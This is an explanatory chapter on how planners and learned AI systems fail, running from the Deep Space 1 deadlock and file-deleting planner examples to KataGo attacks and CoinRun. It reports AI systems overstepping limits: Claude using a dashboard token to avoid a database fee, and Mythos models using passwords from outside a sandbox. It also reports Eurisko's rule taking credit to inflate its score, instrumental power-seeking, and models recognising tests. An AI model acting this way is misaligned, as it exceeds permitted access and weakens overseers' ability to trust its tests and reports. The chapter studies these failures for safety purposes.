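The team had based its tests on a six-day scenario and a 12-hour one. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project told the team to keep the camera on, because of concerns about its temperature, and to run the engine for only about 12 hours. The team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one. This removed the spare time between activities that had let the planner fit in more steps without undoing earlier choices. The planner now had to backtrack, and in some cases it did so without making progress until its time ran out.

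Some of the test values were also wrong. The tests assumed that a turn took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. In the asteroid example, two one-hour turns would lengthen the shortest schedule to 165 minutes.

One problem depended on three quantities at once: how long the engine took to start, how long the spacecraft took to turn to the first asteroid, and how soon the next period for taking navigation pictures began. The tests of pairs missed it, and the team came across it by chance while integrating the software. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the search fails only if starting the engine and turning together take longer than the time until the pictures are due. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

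| Engine start (minutes) | Turn (minutes) | Pictures due in (minutes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 180 | 40 needed, plan found |
| 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 needed, plan found |
| 45 | 20 | 100 | 65 needed, plan found |
| 45 | 60 | 180 | 105 needed, plan found |

The combination of 45, 60 and 100 fails because it needs 105 minutes and only 100 are available. Each pair of these values appears together in one of the tests, but no test includes all three. Testing every combination of three would catch this example, but the real quantities could take any value within a range, so the tests would also have to include values close to the critical ones. Nayak and colleagues note that a single equation relating the three quantities would identify the dangerous cases. Their test generator did not use the structure of the domain model, so it could not find that equation.

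By this stage, repairing the software had itself become risky, because every change required another round of tests. A review board rejected 6 of the last 10 changes the team proposed. The team often left a bug in place and adjusted the scenario to avoid it.

To check that the planner could cope with a fault at any point in the two days, the team identified 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change, then ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests revealed two more bugs. The analysis also indicated that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times, or a little over 14 minutes of the two days. The team prepared a procedure for this case and accepted the risk. The estimate applies only to that scenario, and it depends on the engineers having identified those 25 moments correctly.

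### The flight

An unrelated fault on the spacecraft cut the time available for the experiment from three weeks to one, so the team skipped the 12-hour trial and went straight to the two-day scenario. Ground controllers and the spacecraft's own fault protection could each shut down the Remote Agent with a single command.

The experiment began on the morning of 17 May, California time. As the planner worked on its first plan, the team noticed it backtracking much more than in the previous day's rehearsal, which was supposed to have had identical conditions. The plan turned out to be correct. The asteroid file on board differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their unease resembled the objections of people who distrust autonomous spacecraft.

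The team then simulated a fault by feeding the Remote Agent false readings that showed the camera's power switch stuck on. The executive tried several times to turn the camera off, then dropped the plan, and the planner produced a new one that left the camera on. The spacecraft went on to photograph asteroids and start its ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, the engineers realised that the Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the engine. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a deadlock between two of its threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. One thread was supposed to sleep until the other signalled an event. A counter recorded how many events had occurred, so that the thread would not go to sleep if it had just missed one. The deadlock arises like this:

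1. The first thread checks the counter, finds no new event and is about to go to sleep.
2. Before it does, the second thread signals an event, which raises the counter, and then waits for a signal from the first.
3. The first thread goes to sleep without checking the counter again.

Each thread then waits for the other indefinitely. The programmers should have made the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other thread could interrupt.

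*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a news release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, quotes Nicola Muscettola of the Remote Agent team as saying that about 3,000 runs on Earth had never produced this bug. The order in which threads run depends on small differences in timing, and the timing on the spacecraft differed from that on the testbeds, so these runs were much weaker evidence about the flight than their number suggests. If the flight had been another run of the same kind, they would have suggested that the chance of the bug was less than about 1 in 1,000.

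The team wrote a patch and, within about 10 hours, also designed and tested a new six-hour scenario for the remaining 30 per cent of objectives. The project accepted the scenario but declined to send the patch because it had not been tested enough. Managers considered another deadlock very unlikely because of their experience with the ground testbeds. This was a questionable basis, since the same experience had not led them to expect the first deadlock. The decision was still reasonable because the run was short, the controllers could stop it at any time, and the team had prepared a procedure for achieving most of the objectives even if the deadlock recurred. The patch could also have introduced a fault that nobody had prepared for.

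The second run took place on 21 May. While the engine was starting, a message about its state was lost between the spacecraft's ordinary software and the Remote Agent. Without this confirmation, the Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence, and its record of the engine no longer matched the engine's real state. The mismatch turned out to be harmless. The team had known that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages, but had decided that repeating messages regularly was beyond the scope of the experiment. When Bernard and colleagues wrote their report, they did not yet know why the message had been lost.

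The Remote Agent handled three more simulated faults that day, in an electronics unit, a sensor and a thruster. This completed all of the experiment's validation objectives. Each objective was to demonstrate an ability, such as making a new plan after a failure, so the Remote Agent could complete them even on a flight with malfunctions.

### Search failures and software faults

The planner's late problems on the ground were mostly search failures, but both malfunctions in flight arose outside it. The deadlock was an implementation fault in the executive, of a kind that any multithreaded program can have, and the lost message was a communication failure between programs. Smith and colleagues report that the planner showed no faults in flight, and none of the published accounts mentions an unsafe plan.

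That is encouraging, but the planner produced only a few plans in flight, for scenarios the team designed to avoid known difficulties. The ground tests are better evidence of what can go wrong. Of the 233 problem reports about the planner, about 45 per cent concerned its domain model and less than 10 per cent its search engine. The team had concentrated its formal testing on the models and expected this to test the engines as well. This worked better for the planner than for the executive, whose deadlock depended on timing rather than on the team's choice of scenario.

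### Checking every order of events

Model checking can find such timing errors. A model checker takes a simplified version of a program and explores every order in which its threads can take their steps. It resembles a simple planner searching through states, except that it looks for a route to a state that should never occur. If it finds one, it prints the steps. Even two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and ordinary tests may keep repeating the same few.

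Two years before the flight, NASA researchers Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had tried this on part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how they reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and checked it with a program called SPIN. They found five errors, four of which depended on the order of events. In one of them, a thread checked the counters for new events and then went to sleep, missing any event that arrived in between. The same mistake later stopped the executive in flight. The researchers had suggested the right remedy in 1997, but the code that failed in 1999 was in a different part of the executive, written after the study ended. Nobody extended the study to that code because the purpose was to evaluate the method, not to approve the Remote Agent for flight.

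After the deadlock, the same research group tried to find the error over a weekend without help from the people who had already found it. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled these lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. The exercise is therefore good evidence that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error in the whole program without a suspicion to start from.

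The other obstacle was the time needed to build a model. The 1997 model took about 12 person-weeks, although each check then ran in 20 seconds or less. The researchers also simplified the program by hand, without proving that the model preserved all of the program's errors. A model checker's guarantee, like a planner's, covers only the model, so the checks could miss errors in the program itself.

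Bernard and colleagues recommend formal methods of this kind for the engines of systems like the Remote Agent, because later missions can reuse the engines unchanged and share the cost. Domain models differ between spacecraft, and the team had no equally thorough way to check them. Even small changes to a model required laborious testing, because its parts could rest on conflicting, unwritten assumptions.

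## A file-deleting software agent: goals that leave things out

Spacecraft engineers had reviewed a list of requirements, so the Remote Agent's team could test plans against it. A planner on an office computer may get only a one-line goal, which leaves out most of what its user would object to. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) raised this problem for classical planners. The title refers to the science fiction of Isaac Asimov, whose robots must put protecting people ahead of obeying them. In one of the paper's examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of scientific papers, without first copying them to tape.

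The file deletion is a thought experiment, and neither author reports that it happened. But they had built an agent of this kind at the University of Washington, called the Internet Softbot (short for software robot). *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how its planner turned a user's request into a sequence of file commands, emails and database searches.

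Suppose the disk is 90.3 per cent full and a file called paper.tex takes up 0.5 per cent of it. Deleting the file brings disk use down to 89.8 per cent, so a plan with this single step is correct. Copying the file to tape first would add a step, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will delete the file without a backup. Etzioni and Weld point out that a sound planner doesn't prevent this, because many plans may reach the goal and their side effects differ. This is a goal error, because nobody told the planner that the file mattered, and it can occur even when the domain model describes deletion perfectly.

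### Two kinds of constraint

Weld and Etzioni proposed giving the agent standing constraints that apply to every request. The stricter kind, dont-disturb, forbids the agent to violate a condition at any step. To protect files that have no backup, the condition C(f) is that file f is on tape or still exists on the disk. If W0 is the starting state and W1 to Wn are the states after each of the plan's n steps, the plan must satisfy this rule for every file f and every step j:

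if C(f) is true in W0, then C(f) is true in Wj

The rule covers only violations that the agent itself adds. If a user's files must be private and one of them is already readable by everyone, the agent does not have to fix it. This limit also ensures that dont-disturb constraints never contradict each other, since a plan that does nothing satisfies all of them. Ordinary requirements can contradict each other, and no program can detect this in every case.

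The weaker kind, restore, lets the agent violate a condition along the way if it restores that condition by the end. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, and restore(compressed(f)) makes it compress them again afterwards. The planner first finds a plan for the user's goal, then adds steps to clean up. The cleanup fails if two actions would achieve the goal and the planner picks the one whose side effects it can't undo. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they tried, and they suggest that most actions on computers and in kitchens are easy to reverse.

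When these demands conflict, dont-disturb comes first, then the user's goal, then restore. An agent that can free disk space only by destroying unsaved work must refuse the request. One that can carry out a request only by leaving a file uncompressed should go ahead.

### Four responses to a dangerous step

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each dont-disturb constraint. Deleting paper.tex makes "still exists on the disk" false, so the condition now depends on whether the file is on tape. It isn't, so the action is a threat. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses:

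1. Disavow: ignore the threat if the effect was already true at the start. This would apply if paper.tex had already been missing, but it exists, so this response fails.
2. Confront: if the effect occurs only under certain circumstances, make sure they don't arise. Suppose a command empties a folder but skips files marked as protected. The planner could mark paper.tex as protected before using it. Ordinary deletion has no such exception, so this response fails too.
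3. Evade: make the condition true in another way. The planner adds the subgoal that paper.tex be on tape, which leads it to copy the file before deleting it.
4. Refuse: leave the deletion out and look for another way to free space, such as deleting a file that already has a backup.

The agent must therefore evade or refuse. If it cannot reach the tape drive and finds no other way to free space, it returns no plan.

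Each comparison is fast because the work grows only with the number of effects times the size of the constraint. The total search time is harder to predict. Refusing some actions leaves fewer options to examine, but the planner may have to look much further for a safe plan and may not find one in time. Weld and Etzioni had considered giving every state of the world a numerical value and asking for the best plan. They preferred constraints because the planner could then stop at the first acceptable plan, whereas finding the best one might mean examining them all. However, their constraints cannot express a trade-off, so a scratch file that nobody needs gets the same protection as a finished thesis.

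### What the constraints cannot catch

The proposal works only if someone has accurately listed everything that matters. Suppose the domain model also contains an action that empties a file without removing it. Emptying paper.tex frees the same space and leaves the file on the disk, so the plan satisfies the constraint but destroys the paper. The user meant to protect the text, but the constraint requires only that the file exist. One could add a constraint on the contents, and then perhaps another on who can open the file.

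The domain model must also record side effects, so Weld and Etzioni require every action description to list everything the action changes. If deleting a font file stops other people's documents from printing, and the model has no fact for whether a document can print, no constraint can protect the documents. The defence against goal errors therefore fails when the domain model leaves out this kind of side effect.

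Finally, the method keeps the classical assumptions that the agent knows the starting state and that nothing else changes the world. On a shared computer, a colleague might add a chapter to paper.tex after the agent has copied it to tape but before the agent deletes it. The model would still record the file as backed up, but the new chapter would be lost. Weld and Etzioni call weakening these assumptions the most important open problem. The Softbot worked on the internet, where both assumptions are false. Etzioni and Weld describe the safety ideas as preliminary and not yet built into the Softbot.

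Weld and Etzioni also wanted the agent to be thrifty with valuable resources and vigilant, meaning that it would stop people from harming themselves. Both goals were hard to define. An omelette uses up eggs, so a rule against using anything up would forbid cooking, and finding the plan that uses the fewest resources may again require examining every plan. A vigilant agent has no information about what other users are trying to do, so it might tidy up while somebody is still working. It might also keep checking for dangers instead of carrying out useful requests. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

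### Counting side effects

Later researchers looked for ways to avoid side effects without listing each one. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, defined several measures of side effects for classical planners to minimise. The simplest counts the facts that the plan changes. It needs no list of what matters, but it treats all facts as equally important. Deleting one large, irreplaceable file changes one fact about which files exist, while deleting 300 temporary files changes 300, so minimising this count favours deleting the irreplaceable file.

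Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, also measured how much a plan limits what others can do afterwards. In one test problem, a robot truck driving to a factory leaves oil on every square it crosses, and animals can no longer enter those squares. Suppose two routes each cross six squares, but one cuts the animals off from water. Both change the same number of facts about oil, so only a measure that includes the animals' goals favours the route that leaves them access to water. One version of the method preserves the goals others can reach, and another preserves their policies, the particular ways they can act.

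Klassen and colleagues translate these aims into ordinary planning problems with costs, so existing planners can solve them. The planner can then weigh a small disturbance against a large one, a comparison that dont-disturb could not express. But it has to look for the lowest-cost plan, the kind of search Weld and Etzioni had wanted to avoid. Someone still has to specify whose goals count and what those goals might be. If the list omits the colleague who needs paper.tex, the planner won't count the harm to that colleague as a cost of deleting the file.

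Other work has made strict prohibitions more efficient to enforce. The simplest method is to discard each forbidden state when the search reaches it. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) developed planners that learn during the search which states inevitably lead to a forbidden one, so they can abandon those paths earlier. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than the simplest method. An avoid condition must be false throughout the plan, even if it was true at the start, so unlike dont-disturb, it makes no allowance for existing problems.

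None of these methods can count a side effect that the model leaves out. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider incomplete models inevitable for systems that operate outside controlled settings. More detailed models could help, and programs that learn a model from data may produce one with far more facts than a person would write down. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that people are more likely to forget something when they write a goal for such a model, because plans can change so many things in it. They add that the planner can also detect changes its users never thought of and ask about them before it acts.

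### Why planners seek access

Some of the side effects that worry people most involve the agent acquiring things such as passwords, permissions or money. A planner can pursue these without desiring them if, like STRIPS, it turns the preconditions of a chosen action into subgoals.

Etzioni and Weld give a harmless example. The Softbot could find a person's email address with a program called netfind, which needs the person's workplace as input. When asked for the email address of the researcher David McAllester, the Softbot would find out where he worked without being told to, by searching for a technical report he had written and reading his institution from it. It would then pass the institution to netfind.

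The planner handles access the same way. Suppose paper.tex is in a folder that only an administrator can change. "Has administrator access" is a precondition for deleting the file, so the planner looks for an action that would make it true. If the model contains two such actions, asking the administrator and using a password stored in a file, the planner chooses between them by action cost or plan length unless a constraint rules one out. If every route to the goal requires access, every correct plan includes getting it, even if the planner searches forward from the starting state instead.

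Administrator access also helps with many goals. Installing a program, reading a colleague's calendar and freeing disk space may all require it, so someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal can still predict that the agent may try to get it. AI safety researchers call such widely useful steps instrumental subgoals. They worry that a capable agent would seek power, or resist being switched off, because these would also help with many goals.

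A classical planner has a weaker version of this tendency. It stops when it reaches the goal, and gaining more access than the goal requires would make the plan longer. It also doesn't plan against being switched off, because its model includes nobody who could do that. That protection disappears if its designers add such people to the model. Weld and Etzioni's constraints can then help limit the planner's access. If "does not have administrator access" is a restore condition, the planner tries to give up that access at the end, whereas a dont-disturb condition keeps it from gaining access at all.

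### A rule that took credit

Goals expressed as scores can also leave things out. One of the oldest known cases of a program exploiting its own score comes from Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed before he began Cyc. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program used rules of thumb, stored as explicit statements, to explore subjects such as circuit design and a war game with model fleets. Eurisko could also create new rules by editing existing ones or drawing on its own mistakes.

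Each concept and rule in Eurisko had a number called its Worth, which changed with experience. The journalist George Johnson gives the example of the energy gun in the war game. Its Worth started at 500 out of 1,000 and eventually fell to 100, because Eurisko found that armour easily protected ships against the gun. Eurisko also recorded which rule had created each new concept.

One of the first rules Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached a Worth close to the maximum. Lenat could not understand why until he watched it closely and saw that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Worth was supposed to reflect how much a rule contributed, but it depended on records that the rules could change. Lenat found this kind of problem hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add.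 He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

Eurisko made a similar mistake with its own code. One of its rules recommended replacing a function with another that could often do the same job using fewer resources. This led it to prefer a faster way of joining two lists, which overwrites one of them instead of copying it. Any other part of the program that still needed the original list could no longer use it. The rule was based on time and memory and didn't include this damage, just as the disk goal didn't include the papers. Eurisko later defined a category of functions that were fast but dangerous.

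Unlike a pure solver such as a classical planner, Eurisko learned from experience, but it did so by writing and revising explicit rules rather than by fitting a function to data. H59 therefore shows that a program can game a measure without statistical learning, although a single case cannot show how often symbolic programs do so. To game a measure, a program needs a way to try many possibilities, a score that selects among them, and some possibility that raises the score without doing what the score is meant to reward.

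### A learned agent and a paid database

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's language model, Claude, took unintended actions on real websites. In some of them, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, a kind of electronic pass. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one of these cases arose while a researcher at the company was using a version called Mythos 5. A US state agency charged for querying a database, but its public dashboard gave every visitor a token, and the model used one to query the database without paying. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

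A classical planner could do the same. If its only goal was to have the data, and its model included taking a token from the dashboard and using it to query the database, it would do this whenever it cost less than paying the fee. In both systems, the token is a means to the data, and the fee doesn't prevent its use unless something gives paying priority over the task.

The planner's owner can supply that priority by adding a dont-disturb condition that the agent has paid or does not have the data. The planner will then never return a plan that breaks this rule according to its model. The user of a learned agent can add an instruction not to bypass fees, and this may well work, but the instruction is one more input to a function whose parameters came from training. Training can also give a system a goal that differs from the one its developers intended, and that goal is not written in a file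 that people can read.

According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic's remedies include fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions, and adding measures that detect and block such behaviour. These measures blocked every reported case in the company's tests, which is encouraging but is weaker evidence that they would block workarounds nobody has seen yet. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude looks for a way around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. This description doesn't identify what in Claude's training caused the behaviour, whereas a planner's user can trace the token back to the precondition it satisfied.

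The planner also has fewer ways to surprise people, because it can use only the actions in its model. Mythos 5 found the token on its own, but somebody would have had to describe it to the planner. This limit makes the planner easier to contain but less useful, and the difference between the two systems shrinks as people add actions. The Softbot's designers meant it to take on new internet services as they appeared.

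A person can read a goal and still miss what it leaves out. The goal "disk use below 90 per cent" is clear, and the user in the thought experiment would have noticed nothing wrong with it until the papers were gone. The Softbot's planner would have needed someone to write down that people value their unpublished papers. A language model will have learned this from its training text, though it might still delete the papers.

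## A pneumonia model, a Go program and a game agent: how learned systems fail

People don't have to write down everything a system needs to know if it learns from data, but the system can also learn things nobody intended. A well-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper.

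### Asthma and the risk of death

Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks predicted most accurately. On one set of records, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up fixed weights for each fact about a patient. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

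Another program in the project learned if-then rules from the same records. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the records was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

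Some invented numbers show how treatment can reverse the pattern:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 30 of 100 died (30%) | 75 of 1,000 died (7.5%) |
| Without asthma | 30 of 1,000 died (3%) | 1,080 of 9,000 died (12%) | 1,110 of 10,000 died (11.1%) |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients under either kind of care, but less often overall, because 90 per cent of them receive intensive care, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A program that predicts risk before admission has no information about the care that will follow, so it learns the overall pattern in the last column. If a hospital relied on this pattern and gave all 1,000 patients with asthma ordinary care, about 300 of them would die instead of 75.

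Developers usually check a learned model on records they kept out of its training. This check could not have revealed the error, because the patients in those records had received the same special treatment. Removing the asthma rule would probably have made the model look slightly worse on the check. The error was one of generalisation, since the prediction was correct for patients treated as before and would have become wrong only when hospitals used it to change the treatment. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) notes that such a model is fine for a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. Better records are hard to get, because it would be unethical to withhold intensive care from people with asthma to see how many die.

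A rule taken from medical knowledge would not contain this error. Its author would reason that asthma already makes breathing harder, so pneumonia is more dangerous for a patient who has it. That conclusion does not depend on how hospitals treated earlier patients. A doctor who relied only on memories of how such patients had fared could make the same mistake, though. Written rules also have gaps, such as MYCIN's failure to account for fluid loss in cholera.

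### A learned model that doctors could correct

The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on real patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, such as retraining the networks without that information, but they were more worried about similar errors that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

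Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the original data sets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a type of model that is almost as easy to read but more accurate. It calculates a risk score for each patient:

score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ...

Here b is a baseline, x1, x2 and so on are facts such as age and temperature, and each function f is a curve learned from the data. The model also has a few terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a probability of 10 per cent. An age of 86 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If everything else is average, the score is then −0.85 and the probability is 30 per cent.

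Doctors can inspect each curve separately. The asthma curve showed a lower risk, and they could delete or redraw it without changing the rest of the model. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s, so the worry about undiscovered errors seems to have been justified. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on that data, so doctors could read the model with very little loss of accuracy.

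Reading a model does not always reveal its mistakes. Caruana and colleagues trained another model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, and it had over 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine carefully. A reader also has to know enough to recognise a mistake. The asthma curve was obviously suspicious, but the researchers could not tell whether the pneumonia model's jump in risk at age 86 was real.

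### Beating a superhuman Go program

Lack of suitable data is less of a problem in Go, because a program can generate its own by playing against itself. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned this way and plays far better than any human. It also has the exact rules, so it doesn't have the domain-model errors that affect planners. Like a planner, KataGo searches through possible moves. A neural network guides which moves it examines and estimates the chance of winning from each position, much as a heuristic estimates the distance to a goal. Unlike an admissible heuristic, the network has no proven limit on how wrong its estimates can be.

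In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs to find KataGo's mistakes. Each attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. One attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, but it lost every game once the researchers prohibited such passes. They then trained another against the corrected program, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

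In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that makes it much stronger than the best human players. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the method by studying the attacker's games, then won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

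In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it won almost half. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions that had more of this training, as well as two other defences. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns learning from each other over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

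| Version of KataGo | Attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
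| May 2024, more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids that capture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input includes information about which moves the rule forbids.

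The defences made new attacks harder to find, and protecting KataGo against an attack that does not change takes little computing power. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Still, every defended version lost many games to some new attacker, usually one that had needed far less computing power than KataGo. Human players handle all the rings easily, despite the differences between them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. Their results date from 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

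A hand-written procedure for counting the empty points next to a group works for a ring as well as for a line. KataGo's search applies the rules of capture just as reliably, but it does not reach the capture until late, so the network has to judge the ring many moves earlier. Replacing the network with hand-written judgements would not have solved the problem, because Go programs that relied on them never came close to professional level and lost to many more people than KataGo does.

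### Running past the coin

KataGo's opponents were looking for its weaknesses, but a learned system can also fail without an opponent, when something that was constant in training changes. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many different levels. An agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, but in these levels the coin was always at the right-hand end.

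The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same points, so the rewards did not favour the intended goal. Running to the right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a failure of capability, such as getting stuck, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that stops working.

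One way to tell whether a failing system is still pursuing a goal is to compare two probabilities for its observed route τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of the route if the system is pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ) is the probability if it is following a fixed pattern of behaviour without a goal. The failure is goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, a route to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a route that got stuck. This calculation quickly becomes impractical for more complex systems.

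This failure also differs from the file-deleting agent's goal error. In CoinRun, the designers rewarded the right thing, and the agent still scored badly by that measure. A planner with the goal "has coin" and a correct description of the level would go to the coin wherever it was. But somebody would have to supply that description, whereas the CoinRun agent learned to play from pixels on the screen.

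More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became much rarer even when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent behaved correctly when it continued to learn in the changed levels, without any rewards there.

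*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that favours training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so levels that separate the intended goal from its substitute appear more often. In a maze where the cheese was nearly always in one corner, the method worked even when only 1 per cent of the available levels had the cheese elsewhere. But it still needs some levels that separate the two goals. Designers can easily think of moving the coin after watching the agent run past it, but in a more complicated task they may not know which features always occur together.

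### Written and acquired objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes the objective that designers write from one that a system may acquire in training. The designers specify what to reward, and a training algorithm, which the paper calls the base optimizer, searches for parameters that make the network score well. Training might produce what the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches through possible plans according to some objective. That objective can differ from the written one, even if the two led to the same behaviour throughout training. Making them agree is the problem of inner alignment.

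The CoinRun experiments do not show that this happened. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system can misgeneralise without searching through plans. The agent may have learned little more than a habit of moving right, but it can miss the coin either way.

It is also hard to tell what goal a system has learned by examining its internals. The CoinRun agent had two parts, a critic that estimated future reward and an actor that chose the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. This suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so examining only the critic would have given the wrong answer.

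A classical planner has no second objective of this kind, because its search uses the goal in the problem file.

### Testing between the test points

A soundness proof for a planner covers every problem people can write in its language, including problems nobody has tried. Engineers still have to test the domain model and the software, as the Deep Space 1 team did, but they can work out from the written description what a correct plan must look like. A trained network's numbers also determine its output for every input, but for large networks, nobody can derive from those numbers how the system will behave in every situation it may meet. Developers have to test it on examples, and good results on two examples do not guarantee a good result on a case in between. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited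 its weakness with rings.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company cannot put a model into every possible environment. The company therefore relies on tests and on observing models in use. Both methods are less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so some of the improvement could be specific to tests. Anthropic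 concedes that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. In its 2026 risk report, the company also says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

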